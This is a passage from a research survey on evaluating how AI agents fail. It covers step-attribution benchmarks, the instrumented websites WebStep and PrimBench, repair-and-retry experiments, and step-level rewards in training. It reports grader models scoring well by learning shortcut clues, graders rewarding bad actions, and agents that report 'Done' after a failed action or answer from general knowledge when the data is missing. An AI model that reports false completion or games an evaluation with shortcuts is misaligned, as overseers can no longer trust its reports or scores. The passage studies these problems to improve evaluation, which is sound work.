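An even simpler clue in the text-game runs is that the agent's written reasoning stops after the inserted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning is right in 310 of 311 runs. Xu and Gao trained two small language models on the labels, and both scored at least 99.7%, enough to top the leaderboard. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error without changing the error itself, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, because they had mostly learned to find where the reasoning stopped. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet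 5, which had no training on these labels, lost at most nine points.

The mix of inserted and natural failures can also change the result of a comparison. Another benchmark, AFTraj, contains both. Xu and Gao report these rates of exact answers:

| Failures | GPT-4.1 | Word-count classifier, one step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 108 inserted errors | 48.1% | 65.7% |
| 55 natural failures | 54.5% | 20.0% |
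| All 163 | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The two graders tie overall, but GPT-4.1 is far better on the failures that agents produced on their own. Task type may explain part of this difference, because every coding failure in AFTraj was inserted.

A lenient measure can also hide the difference between a grader and a trivial strategy. On Aegis, a benchmark for identifying which agents in a team were at fault, blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When only the exact set of agents counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

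RecordRoute's results fit the audit's findings. It found 90.9% of the inserted errors in Who&When Pro, but only 37.5% of the natural failures in Who&When and 27.1% of those in another dataset, TraceElephant. Some of that drop occurs because Who&When Pro's runs are shorter, averaging about six steps compared with TraceElephant's 27, and because it has far more runs to learn from.

The results of two other tests by Duan and colleagues are harder to explain unless their ranker relied on clues. It still found 86.8% of the inserted errors when the content words were masked. On agent systems absent from its training data, it found 49.0% of errors, no better than always choosing the last step (49.4%).

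Xu and Gao point out that a clue in the text may be legitimate, because an inserted error might be obvious enough for a careful reader to spot from that step alone. Their tests can't distinguish this from a trace of the insertion. Either way, the 90.9% doesn't show how well a grader would diagnose a real failure.

All the failures in the earlier tables occurred naturally, so this objection doesn't apply to the scores of 45% to 50% on short Who&When runs, the scores of about 30% to 35% on long ones, the AgentRx results or the OSWorld-Pro comparison. A weaker version still applies to Who&When, where RecordRoute also scores each step from that step's own text and comes within eight points of GPT-5.5. Many of the correct answers may therefore require only noticing a suspicious step, not tracing how an error spread.

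### When people name different steps

A score also depends on whose label counts as correct. Barke and colleagues relabelled 44 of the Magentic-One runs from Who&When and sometimes chose a different step. In one run, the Who&When label marks a failure by the browsing agent. The coordinating agent recovered from that failure by switching to an agent that reads files, but it later invented a file or path, which made the run hopeless. Barke and colleagues chose this later step, so a grader that agreed with them would score zero on Who&When for that run.

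The two definitions make such conflicts likely. Barke and colleagues excuse any mistake that the agent recovered from. Under the Who&When definition, a mistake counts if the run would have succeeded had it been corrected, with later steps allowed to change so that they are correct too. If those steps can change freely enough, almost any early mistake would count. A developer might want to fix both disputed steps, but exact scoring accepts only one answer.

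Doubtful labels probably don't explain most of the graders' errors. The Who&When experts were unsure of at most 30% of their labels. Even if all of those were wrong, a perfect grader would still score about 70%, well above the 45% to 50% that graders score now. The experts may have been too confident, though, and new annotators would give a better estimate of the highest score a grader could get.

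Naming the type of error may be easier than naming the step. In *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model agreed with two people on error types 88.0% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 86.8% of the time. Rosset and colleagues did not test the Universal Verifier's error codes in this way.

Some failed runs may have no decisive step by the agent. Barke and colleagues attributed the critical failure in nine of the 44 Magentic-One runs to a safety policy or an access restriction. If ClawBench's blocker ended the DoorDash run, a grader that had to blame one of the agent's steps would also be wrong, whichever step it chose.

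## What step-level diagnosis adds: instrumented websites and repair experiments

Comparing a grader's answer with people's step labels doesn't show whether the diagnosis is useful. Some researchers have therefore built websites that record an agent's progress, while others give the agent a diagnosis and check whether it then does better.

### WebStep: websites that log progress

Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, introduced WebStep, a benchmark of 1,800 tasks on ten self-hosted websites. Behind each site is a hidden map of meaningful states. A state records where the agent is, including its search terms and filters, and which facts the site has shown it, such as a product's price or seller. The map also defines the meaningful actions, such as running a search or opening an item, each of which may take several clicks and keystrokes. The next state depends only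 on the current state and the action:

s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)

When the agent clicks, the software updates the state first and then draws the page from it. The log of states is therefore exact, and no language model has to interpret screenshots.

The software also fills the site with items for each task, exactly one of which meets every requirement. It can add decoys that look right in the search results but have a mismatch on their own page, such as the wrong seller.

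With this log, Chung and colleagues can separate exploring from executing. Exploration succeeds if the last item the agent opened before first attempting the final action was the right one. The execution rate is the share of runs with successful exploration that went on to complete the task. In one task, the agent had to find Finley Clark's message and react with a fire emoji. An ordinary benchmark would give both Fara-7B and GUI-Owl a zero on this task, although Fara-7B never found the message and GUI-Owl found it but chose the wrong emoji.

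| Agent | Success | Exploration | Execution | Interface steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% | 28.3 |
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% | 18.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.2% | 66.3% | 86.7% | 22.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.7% | 89.4% | 92.4% | 19.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.7% | 14.3 |

The first three agents have similar success rates but work differently. UI-TARS found the right item more often than GUI-Owl but completed the task less often after finding it. Fara took the fewest steps of the three and saw the smallest share of the relevant facts.

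Exploration is the better place to start improving UI-TARS, even though Chung and colleagues call the agent strong at exploring and weak at executing. Their description is true in comparison with GUI-Owl, but it could mislead a developer. UI-TARS failed 51% of its runs because it didn't find the right item, and only about 13% after finding it. With Claude's execution rate and its own exploration rate, it would succeed on about 46% of tasks. With Claude's exploration rate and its own execution rate, it would succeed on about 67%.

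Each agent's execution rate also covers a different set of tasks. UI-TARS found the right item on more tasks than GUI-Owl did, and if the extra tasks were harder to finish, they would lower its execution rate.

The log can also show which kinds of action an agent neglects. For each task, the software works out a shortest solution and records which of five skills that solution requires: searching, filtering, navigating, inspecting an item and taking the final action. On the question-and-answer site, Claude was 30 percentage points more likely than GPT-5.4 to navigate when the solution called for it, but 6.7 points less likely to inspect an item. Any use of a skill counts, so an agent that opened the wrong item still gets credit for inspecting.

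### Where a failed run leaves a successful one

Because all agents move through the same map, Chung and colleagues can line up a failed run with a successful run on the same task. They look for the last state the two runs share before they diverge, and sort these points into three types:

- **Wrong branch:** both runs continue, but with different actions. The failed run's next action was most often opening an item, and for GUI-Owl it was changing a filter in 31% of cases.
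- **Delayed finish:** the successful run takes the final action and the failed run carries on. GPT-5.4 spent 64% of its extra actions inspecting items, while GUI-Owl and Fara spent 48% of theirs navigating.
- **Premature finish:** the failed run takes the final action too early. For the three small agents, 10–16% of the actions they skipped were searches, compared with 1–3% for GPT-5.4 and Claude.

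These differences suggest training each agent on different examples. GUI-Owl might need examples of using filters, and the small agents might need examples that show when a task requires a search.

However, the step where a failed run diverges from a successful one may not be the step that made it fail. The failed run may have taken another valid route and gone wrong later, or it may have had several chances to return. To test whether the divergence mattered, researchers could restart the agent many times from the state the two runs shared and count how often it recovers.

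Differences between agents also grew with the number of decoys. When the decoys increased from one to three, Claude and GPT-5.4 lost about 10% of their exploration success, while the other agents lost 26% to 49% of theirs.

### PrimBench: adding one obstacle at a time

*PrimBench* takes a more experimental approach. It has 519 tasks on seven imitation websites, including an email service and a shop, and 530 variants that each add one obstacle. Each obstacle targets one of seven abilities: identifying the right element, planning, keeping track of progress, backtracking, waiting, exploring and verifying results. A drop in success from the original task to the variant should reveal a weakness in the targeted ability.

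For example, an agent has to star an email, and the server answers the first two attempts with a temporary error. The agent can succeed if it tries again, but fails if it reports "Done" instead. In other variants, the page displays "Saved" although the server has discarded the change. A program grades the run by comparing the server's data with the changes the task required, and deducts points for changes the user didn't ask for.

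The abilities overlap more than this design allows for. *PrimBench* uses the temporary error to test patience, but the agent must also notice that the star never appeared, which tests verification. Its catalogue lists some obstacles under two or more abilities. The paper lists eight models to test but reports no scores, so there is no measured evidence yet that the variants isolate the abilities they are meant to test. Agents' results vary from run to run, so a fair comparison would also need several attempts at each version of a task.

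*WebPageBench* (2026) makes a narrower change, using one switch to replace a single control on the page. The instruction and the conditions for success stay the same, so a difference in success rate reflects how the control works. This comparison supports weaker claims about the agent's underlying abilities, but the result is easier to interpret.

### What imitation websites leave out

Recording this much detail makes WebStep less realistic than the live web. It has no personalised recommendations, slow-loading content, third-party services or complicated logins, and agents can only click, type and scroll. Its tasks come from templates with one correct answer, whereas real requests can be vague or have many acceptable outcomes.

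Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both succeeded on more than 80% of WebStep tasks but did far worse on ClawBench's live websites, even with the better of its two harnesses. The two benchmarks also use different tasks and software, so the live web doesn't explain the whole gap. But anti-bot checks and failed logins were common in the ClawBench failures, and a developer who studied only WebStep would not see them.

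### Giving the agent a diagnosis

A diagnosis might also help an agent succeed on another try after a failure. *AgentDebug* looks for the root cause of a failed run, writes corrective feedback and lets the agent try again. Its researchers also built AgentErrorBench, a set of human-labeled failed runs. According to the project's code page, ulab-uiuc's *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, the set has 100 runs on household tasks in a text game, 50 on general research questions and 50 on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

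*AgentDebug* was 17% better than the strongest alternative at identifying the step where an agent went wrong, and its feedback raised task success by a relative 26%, which would take an agent from 50% to 63%. But agents sometimes succeed on a second try without any help, and general advice may also make them more careful. Attributing the gain to locating the step would require comparing this feedback with plain retries and generic feedback.

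The same caution applies to *DoVer* (2025), which edits a message or plan at the suspected point of failure and lets the run continue. This turned 18–28% of failed runs on research and web questions into successes. The interventions confirmed or refuted 30–60% of the guesses about what had gone wrong and left the rest undecided.

Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, did include generic feedback as a comparison. They tested agents on simulated customer service and phone-assistant tasks, with GPT-4.1 judging whether the agent met each subgoal. Their tool collects the subgoals that the agent missed or that the judge was unsure about, identifies the errors, and groups similar ones. The researchers then added these errors to the agent's instructions. They compared this with a published method that warns the agent about generic errors, such as leaving out a required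 detail, and with a version of that method that warns about the agent's own errors instead.

The scores below measure how much of the task the agent completed and how early, up to a maximum of 1. They use the best of 20 attempts at each airline task and the best of eight at each assistant task. Each cell shows the score with a simulated expert user, then with a simulated novice.

| Tasks and agent | No feedback | Generic errors | Agent's own errors |
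|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o mini | 0.54 / 0.41 | 0.50 / 0.41 | 0.57 / 0.43 |
| Airline, GPT-4.1 | 0.64 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.41 | 0.63 / 0.51 |
| Assistant, GPT-4o mini | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.95 |
| Assistant, GPT-4.1 | 0.96 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.96 |

Warnings about the agent's own errors did better than generic warnings in six of the eight comparisons, but the average advantage was only 0.025. The airline rows cover five tasks, chosen because the agents had done badly on them, so one task could change the result. On the assistant tasks, generic warnings produced much of the gain.

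The agents without feedback had the same number of attempts, so extra attempts don't explain these gains. The feedback lists errors that recur across runs, without identifying which step went wrong in a particular run. The experiment is therefore evidence that knowing common mistakes can help, but it doesn't show whether locating the decisive step also helps.

*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) suggests that specific feedback adds even less value. In its experiments, small language models rewrote robot-control programs that had failed. Feedback on the failed attempt rescued 18.1 percentage points more programs than generating another program did, and 2.3 points more than feedback from a different attempt (95% confidence interval −1.1 to 5.6). Most of the benefit apparently came from having feedback of that kind, whether or not it described the right failure.

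### Repairing a run from the middle

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran the missing comparison on web tasks. The study collected 536 failed runs by three multi-agent systems on tasks from WebArena Verified and AssistantBench. Its software can replay a run's recorded messages and tool results up to a chosen point and then let the agents continue live. It checks for symptoms such as repeated actions or a broken requirement, stops at a suspicious point and adds an instruction suited to the symptom.

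| Method | Attempts allowed | Failed runs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again with no feedback | 3 | 6.9% |
| Start again after self-reflection | 3 | 4.3% |
| Start again with a critic's advice | 3 | 3.7% |
| Continue from a random point | 1 | 3.7% |
| Continue from the last point | 1 | 1.3% |
| Continue from a suspicious point, with an instruction | 1 | 20.1% |

Reflection and criticism did worse than a plain retry. Targeted repair rescued 108 runs with one attempt each, while up to three plain retries per run rescued 37. This is the strongest evidence here that diagnosis can help a web agent recover.

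The repair experiment still doesn't show how much the choice of location helped, as Luan and colleagues acknowledge, because the targeted repair changed both where the agents resumed and what they were told. Giving the same instruction at a random point, or resuming from the suspicious point without an instruction, would separate the two effects.

Luan and colleagues also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed, so a single success after feedback is weak evidence that the feedback helped. A run can also succeed without fixing the original fault. In one case, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, but the pages they retrieved lacked the data. On a plain retry, they gave the accepted answer, 30%, from general knowledge.

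Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured location more directly, with coding agents. They restored a failed run to many different steps and let the agent continue several times from each. The share of continuations that succeed estimates

V(h_t) = probability that the agent succeeds if it continues after step t

A large drop in V marks a step that caused the agent to fail the task. In one run, V fell from 9 successes in 32 to none when the agent searched for the wrong part of the program, well before any visible error. In 30 of 47 failed runs, however, the chance of success declined over many steps, so no single step was decisive.

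Shen and colleagues had language models label the first mistake in the same runs. V did not drop at 66% of the labelled steps. They then estimated what would happen if the agent restarted the task at a chosen point with its remaining steps. Restarting where the measurements favoured it raised expected success from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the step a model had labelled lowered expected success by 3 to 8 points, partly because the models also labelled steps as mistakes in successful runs, which the agent would then abandon.

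That comparison favours the measurements, because Shen and colleagues assumed that using them would never stop a run that was going to succeed. The measurements also took about 331 continuations per failed run, far too many for everyday use. A live website usually can't be restored to an earlier state, though an imitation such as WebStep could be.

### Rewarding steps during training

Developers can also use step scores to train an agent. With an outcome reward alone, every action in a failed run gets the same penalty, including the useful ones. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, add a second term:

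A_t = A_outcome + α × A_process,t

Both A terms measure how many standard deviations a score is above or below average, and α sets the weight of the process score. If a failed run has an outcome term of −1 and α is 0.5, a step whose process score is one standard deviation above average gets −0.5, and a step one standard deviation below gets −1.5. Training therefore discourages the step with the lower process score more strongly.

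Keeping the outcome term matters because a process score alone could reward an agent that worked well but produced nothing useful for the user. Rosset and colleagues warn that combining the two judgments makes rewards either too lenient or too harsh. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) cites an earlier system, RLAnything, in which adding step rewards to outcome rewards consistently beat outcome rewards alone, including for agents that use graphical interfaces.

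*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared sources of step rewards for a small web agent. The agent proposed several actions for the same page, and a grader passed or failed each one without carrying it out. All the trained versions learned from pages in successful runs.

| Source of step rewards | Success on WebVoyager |
|---|---|
| No training | 27.5% |
| Match with the action in the successful run | 34.7% |
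| Grader: Qwen3-VL-4B | 36.6% |
| Grader: GPT-5 mini | 36.8% |

Simple matching produced most of the gain. The graders added about two points, which could be chance, since the margin of error on each score is nearly four points even with all 643 WebVoyager tasks. Their main advantage is that they can also score actions from failed runs, where there is no correct action to match.

### When the grader rewards a bad step

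A grader that wrongly passes a bad action gives it the same reward as a good one. Suppose an agent proposes eight actions and the grader passes three, one of them by mistake. The method used for *PRO-CUA* subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. All three passed actions then get +1.29 and the other five get −0.77, so training makes the bad action more likely along with the two good ones.

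On average, a good action earns 1 − FNR and a bad one earns FPR. The difference is 1 − FNR − FPR, the same J that shrinks the gap between two agents' reported scores. Shang and colleagues' tests on desktop actions that people had labelled good or bad give these values:

| Grader | FPR | FNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, first prompt | 38% | 8% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5, second prompt | 14% | 35% | 0.51 |
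| Qwen3.6-27B, first prompt | 63% | 5% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, second prompt | 28% | 30% | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Shang and colleagues' method | 27% | 12% | 0.62 |

Their method first divides the run into groups of steps with the same subgoal, so the grader can use later steps in the group to judge an earlier one. The grader still credited more than a quarter of the bad actions. Changing GPT-5's prompt cut its false positives by more than half but left J almost the same, because GPT-5 then rejected many more good actions.

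This may be why leniency made little difference in *PRO-CUA*. Qwen3-VL-4B gave an average reward above 0.7 and GPT-5 mini about 0.5, yet the agents trained on their rewards scored within 0.2 points of each other. If a grader passes every proposal for a page, all the rewards equal the average, so the agent learns nothing from that page, including bad habits.

A grader's consistent mistakes are more dangerous than random ones. If a grader always accepts an unchecked filter, for example, training will keep reinforcing that omission. The *PRO-CUA* comparison can't rule this out, because it reports average rewards and not how many bad actions each grader passed. Its success rates also come from GPT-5 reading the agent's runs, so they could count runs as successful despite bad habits that GPT-5 also misses.
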